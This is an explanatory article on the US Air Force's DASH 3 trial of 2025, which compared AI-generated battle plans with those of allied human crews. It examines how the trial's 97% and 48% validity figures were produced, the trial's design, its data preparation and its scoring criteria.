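# How the US Air Force's fall 2025 DASH trial scored AI and human battle plans

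## What the trial was and what the Air Force reported

DASH 3 was a two-week experiment that the US Air Force ran in downtown Las Vegas in September 2025. Six companies and one in-house team of military programmers supplied software that draws up battle plans, and the Air Force compared the software's plans with those of military crews from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. DASH stands for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, and this was the third sprint of the year.

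The results came out in a press release on 5 January 2026. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, quoted Col. John Ohlund, director of the office that led the trial, as saying that AI systems had shown they could generate plans "in under one minute". Their recommendations were "up to 90% faster than traditional methods", and the best tool showed "97% viability and tactical validity". Henley wrote that people typically took around 19 minutes and that 48% of their options counted as "viable and tactically valid".

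The 90% figure measures speed, and the 97% figure measures quality. They are easy to confuse because Ohlund gave both in one sentence and the previous sprint, DASH 2, produced a quality figure in the same range. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the official account of DASH 2, reports that "more than 90%" of one tool's recommendations would have been valid after a single fix to its algorithm. In the Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools, thanks in part to Wright-Patt AFRL*, Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist with the Air Force Research Laboratory, said that DASH 3 showed a 90% improvement in speed and that the recommendations were still valid.

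The comparison of validity rates (the share of plans judged viable and tactically valid) is also between the best single tool, at 97%, and the human crews combined, at 48%. Henley called the results "initial", and the Air Force has published no final ones.

### Air battle managers and courses of action

An air battle manager is an officer or enlisted specialist who directs aircraft and other forces during a fight, from a ground station or a radar aircraft. The battle manager has to find forces that can meet incoming requests, often several at once. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, which was reported from a visit to the second sprint, the choice depends on the target, which friendly forces are free, the weather and the risk to civilians. Capt. Steven Mohan, a battle manager at the sprint, said the harder requests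 are slow because he might have to find one weapon on one aircraft, a second weapon on another, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link, all together.

The problems go beyond a battle manager's authority. An Air Force battle manager cannot order an action in space or cyberspace, Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. They prepare options for such actions, as a staff officer would, and a commander decides.

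The battle manager prepares a course of action (COA), a proposed plan that sets out which forces do what, and in what order, to solve a given problem. The plan has to serve the commander's intent, a short statement of purpose and desired result. Henley said a COA may lay out a long-range strike from finding the target to hitting it, deal with jamming and radio frequencies, or move aircraft to other bases.

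Ohlund gave the example of a bomber that could approach its target from several directions, each with different risks and support needs, such as refuelling, reconnaissance, a cyber operation or the suppression of air defences. A problem like this has many acceptable answers and probably no answer key, so a validity rate depends on somebody's judgement of whether each plan would work.

### The Transformational Model

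The Air Force took the trial's plan-writing task from the Transformational Model for Decision Advantage, which Col. Jonathan Zall began to develop in 2022. The model breaks command and control, the work of directing forces, into 52 decisions. Each entry describes one decision and the information needed to make it. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, the 52 fall into four areas: battle command, battle planning, battle analysis and battle management. Battle management has 13 of them, and the output of one feeds the next.

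The Air Force's descriptions of the model fit a specification much better than they fit software. The model lists the decisions, and companies then write "microservices", small programs that each handle one decision and pass the result along. Press coverage has sometimes taken the model for software, and Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* introduced it as an AI that the Air Force had developed. The best explanation of the name came from an Air Force official, who told Breaking Defense that military decisions aim at transformations, such as turning a tank into "a non-tank".

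Zall argues for the model in Brown's *Air Force plans to add ‘science’ to the ‘art’ of war*, saying that calling battle management an art tends to end the conversation just where engineers could contribute. Once the Air Force has separated the decisions, it can ask whether a machine could make each one and tell a company exactly what to build.

Comparing people with machines was only part of what the organisers wanted to learn from DASH 3. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund described two hypotheses behind the 2025 sprints. The first concerned decision advantage and whether industry had tools that the Air Force could buy and put to use quickly. The second concerned whether the model's descriptions of the decisions and their underlying requirements were good enough for outsiders to build from.

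Generating courses of action is one of the 13 steps in the battle management model, as Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The headline figures, including the 97%, cover only that step and don't measure how well software would do on the other twelve, or on all 13 in a row.

### The three sprints of 2025

Each sprint in 2025 covered one decision from the battle management list. Suppose a radar picks up an unidentified missile launcher. Somebody has to decide whether it calls for action and what kind of action is allowed (DASH 1), pick the asset that will act (DASH 2), and build the rest of the plan around that choice, including tankers, jammers, routes and timings (DASH 3).

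DASH 1 took place in April 2025; official photographs are dated 8 April. It tested software for a function called "perceive actionable entity". Henley (2025) explained in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that the software had to work out which actions, from attack to rescue to resupply, were possible, permissible and desirable towards an object or unit. Four companies and a military coding team took part. Battle managers first worked through a scenario with their usual tools and then through a similar one with the new software. Col. Christopher Cannon, who led the organising office at the time, said that average decision time had fallen seven-fold, that the software had produced three times as many valid solutions, and that its errors were "on par with human error".

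DASH 2 followed in July and August and covered the "match effectors" function. An effector is a weapon or any other asset that can produce a desired effect. For each problem, the software had to rank the available assets from best to worst. The request for proposals gave a tentative window of 21 July to 25 August, according to ExecutiveGov's *DAF Issues RFP for Human-Machine Teaming Decision Advantage Sprint*, and the official photographs date from 29 July. The Department of War reported that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated thirty times as many options as people working without it. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with roughly the same accuracy as people.

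Readers can easily mistake a second set of DASH 2 figures for a DASH 3 result. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Maj. Gen. Robert Claude of the Space Force, who was on the organising team, said that people had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the software ten in roughly eight seconds, though not all of the software's were "completely viable". Claude used the term "courses of action", but DASH 2 tested matching weapons to targets. That is an easier task than producing the full plans of DASH 3, so the two trials' results are not a before and after on one task.

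DASH 3 focused on the function "generate battle courses of action". The clearest short definition is in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026). The software starts with a list of effects, each already paired with the asset that will produce it. It then goes through the list one pair at a time, adding whatever supporting capabilities each action will need from start to finish. This definition comes from a 2026 experiment that chained all three functions together, so the inputs in DASH 3 may have been somewhat different.

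The Air Force had already tried this function once. Brown mentioned a September 2024 sprint at the same battle laboratory, in which airmen and companies used the model to generate courses of action. There are no public scores from that sprint to compare with those from 2025.

### Who ran DASH 3, and when

The Advanced Battle Management System Cross-Functional Team, or ABMS team, led the trial. It belongs to the part of Air Force headquarters that plans the future force, and its job is to tell the service's buyers and industry what command-and-control software should do. The team both set the test and created the Transformational Model, so it had a stake in the test going well. That is fairly common in military experiments, but it matters here because the only published scores come from the team's director and an Air Force press office.

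Henley named three partners. The 805th Combat Training Squadron, better known as the Shadow Operations Center-Nellis (ShOC-N), is the Air Force's battle laboratory for command and control. It hosted the trial at an unclassified site away from its base, which let companies and allied crews take part without lengthy security approvals. The 711th Human Performance Wing, part of the Air Force Research Laboratory, studies how people work with machines and had collected the data on crews' performance and workload in DASH 2. The third partner, the Space Force, probably played a modest part, since Henley reported that its members first worked as operators alongside the software developers in May 2026.

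Sources disagree about when DASH 3 took place, but the evidence puts its start in the week of 15 September 2025. A two-week event would have ended around the 26th. The official photographs, including those in Nesbitt's (2025) *Human-Machine Teaming boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, are dated 24 September. At an Air Force conference that same week, Claude told reporters that he had been there for the beginning of DASH 3 "last week", according to Breaking Defense. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, which drew on the same conference, also described the sprint as ongoing. Frost's interview with the Dayton Daily News also places it in September.

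SIGNAL Media, a trade magazine, is the outlier, dating DASH 3 to December. The same article dated DASH 2 to September, probably because the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* (2025) came out on 19 September, weeks after the event. The Dayton Daily News similarly dated DASH 1 to June, the month of the DASH 1 press release. A release date doesn't explain December, because the DASH 3 release came out in January. But photographs and a general's remark from the time of the trial are much better evidence than a date in a later feature article.

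### What is public

Every published validity rate for DASH 3 comes from one document, the January 2026 release, as do the 19-minute and "up to 90%" figures. Later articles repeat these numbers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

The most informative addition is Ohlund's follow-up interview with Breaking Defense in the days after the release. He described the kinds of problem the organisers set, gave several reasons to be cautious about the comparison with people, and said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use. The SIGNAL Media article draws on interviews with Ohlund and Lt. Col. Shawn Finney, then commander of ShOC-N. It describes how the Air Force picked the companies and who the operators were, but gives no validity rates. Frost's interview adds a researcher's view, and she reports that crews wanted the tools "tomorrow". The Air Force has not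 named the companies.

The contracting papers are partly public. The U.S. Air Force's *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (2025) invited bids for the third sprint, DASH 3, from 11 July to 8 August 2025, so companies were preparing for it while DASH 2 was still running.

No technical report on DASH 3 had appeared publicly by early December 2026, though such reports may well exist. The U.S. Air Force's *Broad Agency Announcement* (2025), the umbrella solicitation for the whole series, has an attachment with a standard description of a "Scientific and Technical Report", so companies in DASH 3 probably owed the government some written account of their work. The solicitation also requires contractors to mark their technical data with distribution statements, which control who may receive a document, so the government may have restricted who can read those accounts.

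The series continued with an experiment in May 2026 that joined the three functions into one workflow, and another sprint that July. In the official account of the July event, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley mentioned quantitative data and software that scored each run in real time, but gave no numbers and cited no report on DASH 3.

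## How the problems were set and who solved them

### The four known problems

Breaking Defense described the four DASH 3 problems that are public. It called two of them standard Air Force tasks (planning an airstrike and rerouting aircraft whose home base had been damaged) and the other two more obscure (gathering intelligence on an anomalous electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled Navy vessel that was adrift). The Air Force has not published the wording of any problem, how many there were, or how many were standard.

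The problems came up during what Capt. Dennis Williams, a Canadian participant, described to Henley as a "coalition-led, simulated combat scenario". The battle in DASH 2 was fairly generic. Lt. Col. Wesley Schultz of ShOC-N told DefenseScoop that friendly aircraft would cross to the enemy side, bomb or shoot something and leave. The 2025 problems also seem to have been reactive, since Ohlund said in a September 2026 release by Henley that the sprints were "moving beyond simple, reactive scenarios" towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Three of the four known problems in DASH 3 were reactive in that something went wrong or turned up and the planner had to respond. No public account explains whether the simulated enemy then reacted to the plan.

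The battle laboratory's staff probably wrote the DASH 3 scenario, though nobody has named the people who did. Henley reported that ShOC-N staff wrote the DASH 1 scenario. The September 2026 release, which covers a later sprint, credits the laboratory's "veteran operators" and their more than 50 years of collective experience, which could describe a group of only three or four people.

### What a full plan contains

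In its July 2025 request for proposals, the U.S. Air Force asked for more than a list of supporting forces. A plan has to join the principal effect, meaning the main thing to achieve, and everything that supports it into a "web of events". The web also has to bring every participant to "some post-execution disposition", so a plan is incomplete until it accounts for where everybody ends up. (The same notice describes the function as ranking possible assets against an effect. That was the DASH 2 task, and the drafters probably copied the sentence from the earlier notice.)

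The Air Force Research Laboratory's earlier *Request for Information (RFI) for DAF Generate Battle COAs Sprint Week* (2024) covers the September 2024 sprint on the same function and gives a little more detail. A plan could offer several paths for each asset, and the planner had to describe each path's usefulness to the mission, cost, and upside and downside risk.

The drifting ship shows how much work this is. The following version is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

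Suppose the ship has lost power 300 nautical miles from the nearest friendly airfield, and a tug can reach it in 12 hours. The commander wants to keep the enemy from capturing the ship without weakening the main battle. The main effect is to keep enemy aircraft and boats away until the tug arrives, and someone has already matched fighters to that job.

At 480 knots, the fighters need a little under 40 minutes to reach the ship. If a pair can stay for an hour and a half before turning back, 12 hours of cover takes eight pairs, or 16 aircraft. With a tanker nearby, a pair might stay for four hours, and three pairs would be enough. So the plan needs a tanker flying an orbit that enemy missiles can't reach, and probably a second one to relieve it. Each new pair has to take off about 40 minutes before the previous pair leaves.

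The ship is drifting at two knots and will move 24 nautical miles before the tug arrives, so the tug has to steer for the ship's future position, and the fighters' patrol area has to move as well.

The fighters then need support. A radar aircraft could watch for approaching threats, and a jammer could interfere with missile radars on the coast. The planner might also request a satellite look at the nearest enemy port, but a commander would have to approve the request. Every aircraft needs a base, a take-off time, a route clear of air defences, and enough fuel. To assess risk, the planner has to estimate the chance that a missile gets through and say which other tasks will go without six fighters and two tankers for half a day. The plan ends with the ship under tow and each aircraft landed on an open runway.

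One wrong entry can make the plan fail. US Air Force fighters refuel through a rigid boom, while Canadian CF-18s use a hose and basket. If the planner sends CF-18s with a tanker that has only a boom, the fighters can't refuel and their cover ends after an hour and a half.

The organisers expected software to produce more of these plans than people could study one at a time. In the request for proposals, they suggested displaying the plans as a hypergraph, a diagram in which one link can join several points. Each link in an ordinary network diagram joins only two points, so it cannot easily show an event that needs a fighter, a tanker and a jammer together.

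### The briefing package

People and software received the same briefing. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that it was "probably about 20 pages of documents", ranging from the commander's intent to spreadsheets on missiles and jammers, including their probabilities of defeating a given target.

Because of those probabilities, planning is partly arithmetic. Suppose a spreadsheet gives a defensive missile a 70% chance of stopping an incoming one. A single shot fails 30% of the time, and two independent shots both fail 9% of the time, so a planner who wants at least 90% protection has to set aside two missiles for every threat. A program does this instantly for every row in the table, but a crew member has to find the row, do the calculation and remember the answer while the next request comes in.

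The numbers were unclassified substitutes for real performance data. Battle managers normally work with the real data on secret networks, and Breaking Defense reported that clearing new software for those networks might take months. Using substitutes avoided that delay but also removed some of the crews' advantage. An experienced battle manager knows roughly what a real missile can do, but a plan based on that knowledge might fail against the numbers in the spreadsheet.

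According to the same article, the new information often overwhelmed the crews, who forgot or misremembered it, while the best tools retained all of it. It would help to know whether the crews could keep the 20 pages open during the runs. If so, their trouble was mostly finding things quickly; otherwise, the trial partly tested their memory rather than their planning.

The tool that scored 97% had a lot of human help before the runs began. Ohlund said its developers "had normalized all the data", adjusted the spreadsheets and "translated all the narratives". Normalising data means putting it into one consistent form, such as using the same units throughout and the same name for a missile in every table. Translating the narratives presumably meant turning prose into something a program can apply. In the ship example, a commander's wish not to weaken the main battle might become a limit of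 six fighters.

DASH 2 had already shown how much this preparation matters. Participating companies told DefenseScoop they struggled to bring the various sources into a common data layer. Capt. Mohan said the tools sometimes generated inaccurate results or failed to recognise a specific message, and that the Air Force could organise its data better. One company suggested releasing the data during the solicitation so that bidders could build around it. The Air Force promised "experiment details" with the DASH 3 request for proposals in July, two months before the trial, but it isn't clear whether these included the spreadsheets.

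Both sides had the same content, but only the software side had specialists to reorganise it. Nobody seems to have done the equivalent for the crews, such as condensing the spreadsheets into a one-page lookup sheet. That would have taken little effort and shown how much of the gap came from how the documents were organised.

### Time pressure and unfamiliar domains

Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the organisers had "challenged the operators outside of their comfort zone for their normal training" and given them one hour to solve multi-domain problems, which draw on forces from more than one of air, land, sea, space and cyberspace. The hour probably covered a whole run of several problems. Ohlund spoke of "problems" in the plural, people typically took around 19 minutes over their courses of action, and a one-hour run in DASH 2 contained roughly 20 problems, though those were simpler.

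He also wanted the operators under stress, because in a real operation they wouldn't be "just sitting there waiting to solve a problem". Maj. Gen. Claude, who visited the trial, told Breaking Defense that the organisers had sat him in front of a scope and that seeing what battle managers go through was "an eye-opening experience".

Most of the crews had trained for air operations, which had already caused trouble in DASH 2, where the simulations included Army missile defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber capabilities. Staff Sgt. Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he didn't have the training to make full use of the other services' systems. When he needs to investigate something, he said, he automatically thinks of the RC-135, a reconnaissance aircraft, although a space asset might do the job without putting an aircraft in danger. The odd electromagnetic signal in DASH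 3 presented almost exactly this situation.

The scenario was new to both the software and the battle managers, as Breaking Defense pointed out, but the novelty was harder on the battle managers. They have habits that help them with familiar problems but hinder them on problems like these. A program that searches a table handles a satellite and a reconnaissance aircraft as two rows with different numbers.

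### Weather by announcement

The simulation could not fully represent weather, so the organisers added it by white carding, which means announcing events that a simulation can't produce. Henley gave airfield closures and delays as examples.

Ohlund and Lt. Col. Finney, whose squadron hosted the trial, described the importance of weather differently. Ohlund told Henley that it "wasn't a primary focus of this experiment" and that the team was committed to integrating weather data into future decision-making models. SIGNAL Media paraphrased Finney as saying that incorporating weather data was a key focus of DASH 3. In a direct quote, he called weather a "dilemma" that the crew has to talk through and find a way around.

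The two accounts are probably compatible. Finney was describing weather as a complication in the scenario, and Ohlund was describing weather data as an input to software. A crew could face an airfield closed by weather even if the software had no weather feed. If that is right, Ohlund's description is the better guide to what the software had to handle in the trial.

The difference could affect the scores in either direction. A crew can act as soon as it hears that a runway has closed, but a program needs somebody to enter the closure. If nobody did, the software planned as if conditions hadn't changed, and its plans should have been worse whenever a card was in play. But if there were only a few cards, or if the people scoring the plans ignored them, the software avoided the kind of problem it had struggled with in DASH 2, where Claude's example of a bad plan was an infrared weapon sent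 out under cloud. The Air Force hasn't said how many cards the organisers played or whether the tools received them.

### The crews

The allied operators came from the Royal Canadian Air Force and Britain's Royal Air Force. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that they were sitting "just as the U.S. operators were", that the organisers rotated them through, and that the group ranged from junior to senior. There is no published account of how many took part or how the organisers divided them into crews.

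Ohlund told Breaking Defense that one of the junior American participants was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare capabilities such as jamming. Another, 1st Lt. Ashley Nguyen of the 964th Airborne Air Control Squadron, told Henley that she had doubted whether technology could handle something as "difficult and nuanced" as building courses of action.

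A mixed group makes sense for testing a tool that the whole force might use. But the 48% is the result for everyone in that group, and a crew of senior planners with an electronic warfare specialist might have done much better. The Air Force has not published scores by experience. In a real operation, the two-year airman could probably have asked a specialist about jamming, but it isn't known whether crews in the trial had anyone to ask.

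### The companies and their tools

The Air Force keeps the six companies anonymous, but one was very likely Rackner Inc., a contractor in Maryland. Federal Compass' *JADPACT GENERATING BATTLE COURSES OF ACTION (GBC) DASH EVENT* records a $10,000 purchase order from the 711th Human Performance Wing to Rackner on 27 August 2025. The wing received 16 offers. Nothing connects Rackner, or any other company, with a particular score.

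In the umbrella solicitation for the series, the U.S. Air Force told bidders to include a short unclassified military vignette showing that they understood the decision in question. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that the staff picked the proposals that showed the best understanding of the problem. He said the organisers also held several academic sessions with industry on the model, its requirements and the outputs they expected. The companies were free to design the rest.

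Claude told The War Zone that many of the DASH 2 companies had continued into DASH 3. Some may have worked on this exact function before, since eight industry teams had attempted it in the September 2024 sprint, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Optimizing decision advantage through human-machine team experimentation*. In the same article, Col. Cannon said some teams had produced software that "made the decision for the human" by the end of that week. The Air Force hasn't published a list of the companies that returned.

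Very little is public about how the tools worked, and the method behind the 97% is unknown. Ohlund warned Henley that large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, may not have been trained on military jargon and acronyms. This suggests that at least one team used an LLM, but he was speaking of risks in general. A planning tool doesn't need an LLM, because a conventional program can list the possible combinations of aircraft, routes and times, discard those that break a rule and rank the rest. The DASH 2 output, some 300 solutions for each problem, looks more like the result of that sort of search than like a chatbot's plans in prose. A team could also combine the two, using an LLM to interpret the commander's intent and a search program to build the plan.

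It is also uncertain whether operators edited the machine plans before scoring. Ohlund called the plans "machine-generated recommendations" and said the tools produced them in under a minute, which leaves no time for a person to read and fix a plan involving several kinds of forces. But the questions in the U.S. Air Force request for proposals concern the human-machine team, including how quickly it makes decisions and how error-free they are. According to the Department of War, the final demonstrations in DASH 2 also compared people using software with people working without it. Nguyen described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a foundation to build on, so operators did work on at least some machine plans.

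The 97% probably applies to plans as the software produced them, after developers had prepared the data by hand. A person may still have had to describe each problem to the tool. In DASH 2, some tools picked up tasking orders by themselves, but DefenseScoop also reported that some developers went through the simulation while airmen gave them extra context.

### The likely order of the runs

The Air Force hasn't published a timetable for DASH 3, but the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Information (RFI) for Transformational Model* (2025) gives one for DASH 1. Both trials lasted two weeks in the same city under the same organisers. The right-hand column below is an inference that moves the DASH 1 plan to the same weekdays in September, assuming DASH 3 began on Monday the 15th.

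| Activity | DASH 1 plan | Same weekdays in DASH 3 (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching sessions and first scenario run | 31 March | 15 September |
| Software development | 1–4 April | 16–19 September |
| Optional checkpoint with a scenario run | 7 April | 22 September |
| More software development | 7–8 April | 22–23 September |
| Final scenario runs with the software | 8–10 April | 23–25 September |

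In DASH 1, the developers watched a crew make decisions in the simulation before they built anything. The crews' run without the software set the baseline, and Henley called the later scenarios "similar but not identical". DASH 2 also had a baseline run, after which the companies repeatedly tested their code in 45-minute simulations. They often sat next to the battle managers, and they used the managers' comments to improve the code.

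If DASH 3 went the same way, the crews produced their 48% early, perhaps on the first day, with data they had just read. The software produced its 97% at the end, after its developers had watched the crews, rehearsed in the simulation and fixed what went wrong. The trial would then have compared the crews' first attempt with something like the software's fifth or tenth. When each side made its scored attempt is the most important unknown in the design, and a timetable would settle it.

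Practice also complicates any comparison of the same crews with and without software. In the May 2026 follow-up, Capt. Adam Sochia told Henley that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and that with the tool it could do five or six. By then the team had also spent a week in the scenario. Practice alone is unlikely to make a crew five times as productive, but it could account for part of the gain, and a simple before-and-after comparison can't show how much.

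An older US Army experiment avoided this problem by using separate teams. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) describes how two teams of eight majors and lieutenant colonels at Fort Leavenworth did the same brigade planning tasks, one by hand and the other with software aids, so neither could carry lessons from one condition to the other. But with only one team in each condition, any difference might have come from the officers rather than the software.

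A trial like DASH would be better designed if half the crews started with the tools and half without, and then swapped. Ohlund said the organisers rotated operators through, which might mean they did something like this, but might equally mean that people took turns at the desks.

### Which side the conditions favoured

Most of the known conditions favoured the software. The briefing was full of numbers, time was short, the problems went beyond the crews' training, and the stress did not affect the software. The companies had also won their places by showing that they understood the task. But the crews knew tactics, could read a commander's intent without anyone translating it, and were competing against prototypes. Claude told Breaking Defense after DASH 2 that a two-week sprint left no time to build in "all the checks and balances".

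Ohlund's reasons for the design were mostly about future wars. The ABMS team's job is to connect the Air and Space Forces, and eventually all the services, so it wanted problems that involve more than one service. In 2026 he told DefenseScoop that multi-domain problems are "the reality of the future fight" and that he wanted computers to go through every possible effect to give commanders a better set of options. Col. Zall had made a similar argument at DASH 2, saying that such problems cross the boundaries between services.

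These are good reasons if the aim is to find out whether software can help an overloaded crew with work it hasn't trained for. The Air Force would gain little from buying tools for tasks that crews already do well. But the same choices make the trial a poor test of whether software plans better than people, because the people were deliberately put at a disadvantage.

Separate scores for each type of problem would be much more useful than the 48% average that the Air Force published. If half the problems were standard and half obscure, for example, crews could have averaged 48% by scoring 80% on the airstrikes and reroutings and 16% on the signals and drifting ships. A commander would draw very different conclusions from those two scores than from the average.

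## Who judged the plans and what counted as valid

According to Breaking Defense, the Air Force evaluated the plans itself and found that at least one of the tools had made fewer errors than the crews. No public account names the raters or describes a written scoring guide. The Air Force also hasn't said whether the raters knew which plans came from software, or how often two raters agreed.

Who judged the plans matters much more for the validity rates than for the speed figures. Anyone can time how long a plan took, but the 97% and 48% validity rates are counts of judges' opinions about whether plans would have worked in a hypothetical battle.

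### The criteria in the contracting papers

The closest thing to a public scoring guide is one sentence in the July 2025 request for proposals for DASH 3. The U.S. Air Force told bidders it would assess the software on the human-machine team's "decision speed, correctness, completeness, and user experience". It also listed questions for the sprint to answer, such as how many decision opportunities the team recognised or missed, how error-free its decisions were, and how confident the operator was in the solution. The notice doesn't define correctness or set a threshold for a valid plan.

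The request for DASH 2, which the tender website BidNet Direct republished, has the same questions and the same four criteria, so nobody seems to have written the criteria with battle plans in mind. A plan with tankers, jammers and a dozen timings can go wrong in far more ways than a match between a weapon and a target. Somebody therefore had to define "correctness" in a way a rater could apply to a whole plan, and an outsider would most like to see the document containing that definition.

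Scoring rules may well exist. In its umbrella solicitation for the series, the U.S. Air Force left the details of each sprint to that sprint's own request and attached a statement of objectives. Either the request or the statement would be a natural place for scoring rules.

In an earlier notice from the organisers, the Department of the Air Force's *Request for Information (RFI) Transformational Model* (2023), the ABMS team said it wanted its model to supply quantitative measures of performance for each decision. It planned to take them in a common "pacing" scenario, a set of short vignettes based on missions that warfighting commands had identified, so that it could compare systems on the same problems. The DASH sprints look like early attempts at such a benchmark. However, the notice mainly asked companies for comments on the model and contains no test of whether a plan is valid.

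The papers for 2026 don't fill the gap. The public description in the Department of Defense's *Call 02 DASH* (2026), which invited bids for that July's sprint, defines decision advantage as consistently making better and timelier decisions than the adversary, but gives no way to measure "better".

### The likely judges

The best evidence about the raters comes from the September 2024 sprint on the same function. The U.S. Air Force reported that battle managers and operators examined each team's solutions during the last two days. Members of the ABMS team considered the same four criteria as in the later requests, plus how well the software measured a plan's utility, cost and risk. If DASH 3 worked the same way, experienced operators reviewed the plans and the ABMS team used their views to produce the results.

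ShOC-N's own operators most likely judged the tactics. They could tell whether a tanker's orbit was safe, whether a jammer would arrive in time to help, and whether any sensible battle manager would take the proposed action. They probably also knew the scenario well, since the laboratory's staff usually write it. That helps a rater spot traps, but people who write a problem tend to have a solution in mind and can mistake an unexpected plan for a wrong one.

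The two organisations most likely to have supplied raters weren't neutral, either, since both had people among the contestants. One of the seven competing teams was in-house, and SIGNAL Media reported that it included airmen from the ABMS team and coders from the battle laboratory. Ohlund, who announced the results, had commanded the host squadron before he took over the ABMS team in June 2025 (Collins, 2026, *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*). There is no sign that anyone favoured the in-house team, and Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the 97% tool came from a company. The more realistic worry is that both organisations wanted the tools as a group to do well.

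Scientists from the 711th Human Performance Wing were also involved. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Fight's On!* (2025), a magazine from one of the wing's divisions, credits Elizabeth Frost and her team with supporting three DASH events. Researchers like these can design a good rating form and measure how long a crew takes, how heavy its workload feels and how much it trusts a tool. But a psychologist would normally need an operator's help to decide whether a jamming plan would work.

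The magazine has a good example of what the laboratory can measure without such help. At the first DASH event, a commercial speech recognition program transcribed the operators' radio calls with a word error rate of 17.5%, which was too high for other software to use the transcripts. The wing's engineers generated over ten hours of artificial radio calls, trained a new model on them and got the error rate down to 6%. Anyone with the recording can check those numbers, because each word in a transcript is right or wrong. Nothing similar exists for a plan to protect a drifting ship. (The engineers expected to use the new model at all later DASH events, so DASH 3 may have produced transcripts of the crews' planning. These would be very useful to anyone who wanted to rescore it.)

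The wing also helped buy the software, placing the $10,000 order with Rackner that Federal Compass lists. An order that small gave it little reason to want a good result.

Software could have done some of the judging. In a September 2026 release about a later sprint, Henley quoted Ryan Hilliard of the Air Force Research Laboratory as saying that a laboratory program assessed each run in real time, both with and without the companies' tools. The program showed "process execution metrics", presumably such as when a request came in, when the crew answered it and which steps it went through. No published account mentions this program at DASH 3. With the right rules, software could also detect when a plan has an aircraft running out of fuel or doing two jobs at once. Whether a plan was tactically wise would be much harder to assess automatically.

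The simplest guess is that operators judged the plans, as they had in 2024, and the 711th measured the crews, as it had in DASH 2.

### Viable, valid and acceptable

The phrase "viable and tactically valid" comes from Henley's January release, which doesn't define it. Ohlund still referred to "viable options" after the May 2026 experiment. In his comments reported in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026), he described early trends and said the data analysis was continuing, but he didn't explain what made an option viable.

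Col. Cannon, who led the ABMS team in 2024, came close to defining a valid plan. He told the U.S. Air Force that he didn't want the machine to ignore good options that were "physically possible and tactically sound". These two criteria are nearly the same as DASH 3's, and they came from the same office and concerned the same function. If the DASH 3 raters thought along these lines, they asked whether the forces could carry out the plan and whether a competent tactician would want them to.

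US joint doctrine also covers something neither question does, which is whether a commander would accept a plan's losses and risks. Joint Publication 5-0, *Joint Planning*, the US military's manual for planning operations that involve several services, has five tests for a course of action. Planners should call a plan valid only if it passes all five. The right-hand column below applies the tests to the drifting ship, where fighters have to keep the enemy away for 12 hours until a tug arrives. The examples and their numbers are invented.

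| Test | What the planner asks | A plan that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Would it accomplish the mission within the commander's guidance? | The last fighters leave three hours before the tug arrives |
| Feasible | Can the force do it with the time, space and resources it has? | The fighters depend on a tanker that can't refuel them |
| Acceptable | Is the gain worth the cost and risk, and does the plan respect limits such as the rules of engagement? | The tanker has a 30% chance of being shot down |
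| Distinguishable | Does it differ in substance from the other plans on offer? | It repeats another plan with two pairs of fighters in a different order |
| Complete | Does it cover who does what, when, where, why and how? | The last pair of fighters has nowhere to land |

The plan with the endangered tanker shows how a plan can pass some of the tests and fail another. Suppose the planner puts the tanker's orbit close to the ship, so that the fighters lose little time on refueling trips. Six fighters are then enough to guard the ship until the tug arrives, which makes the plan adequate. The aircraft, crews and fuel are all available, so it is also feasible. But the orbit is within range of missiles on the coast. A commander who is short of tankers, and who knows that the ship's crew has already been taken off, would probably refuse. The same commander might agree to the same plan if 300 sailors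 were still on board, because the aircraft would then be protecting something more valuable.

A rater could reasonably call this plan viable, and perhaps tactically valid, without deciding whether it is acceptable. No source links the scoring of DASH 3 to the five tests. If the raters used "valid" in the manual's sense, the 97% is a much stronger result than if they checked only whether plans were possible and sound.

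The weaker standard seems more likely. Cannon's wording supports it, as does the word "tactically", which would be unnecessary if the manual's definition applied. The manual is also meant for campaigns and large operations that a staff may plan for weeks, whereas a battle manager has minutes. Ohlund did say that the tools considered risk, along with fuel, timing and routes. But estimating a 30% chance of losing a tanker is different from deciding whether the ship is worth that risk.

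In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025), Maj. Vincenzo Gallitelli of the Italian Army warns against relying too heavily on quantitative metrics in AI-assisted planning generally. He draws on historical failures, including that of Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for much of the Vietnam War. In a trial like DASH, fuel and timing could make up most of the score because they are easy to check, while a commander's priorities, which are harder to check, could be left out.

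"Completeness" is ambiguous, and the ambiguity could have hurt the crews. In the manual, a complete plan is one with no missing parts. Cannon wanted the machine to account for all the assets from start to finish, but he also wanted it to consider all the possible effectors and choices. The second requirement applies to the search that produced the plan, so a crew could write a good plan and still fail it, because nobody can go through every ship, satellite and aircraft in a few minutes. If the raters marked plans down for overlooking a better option, the crews were bound to lose.

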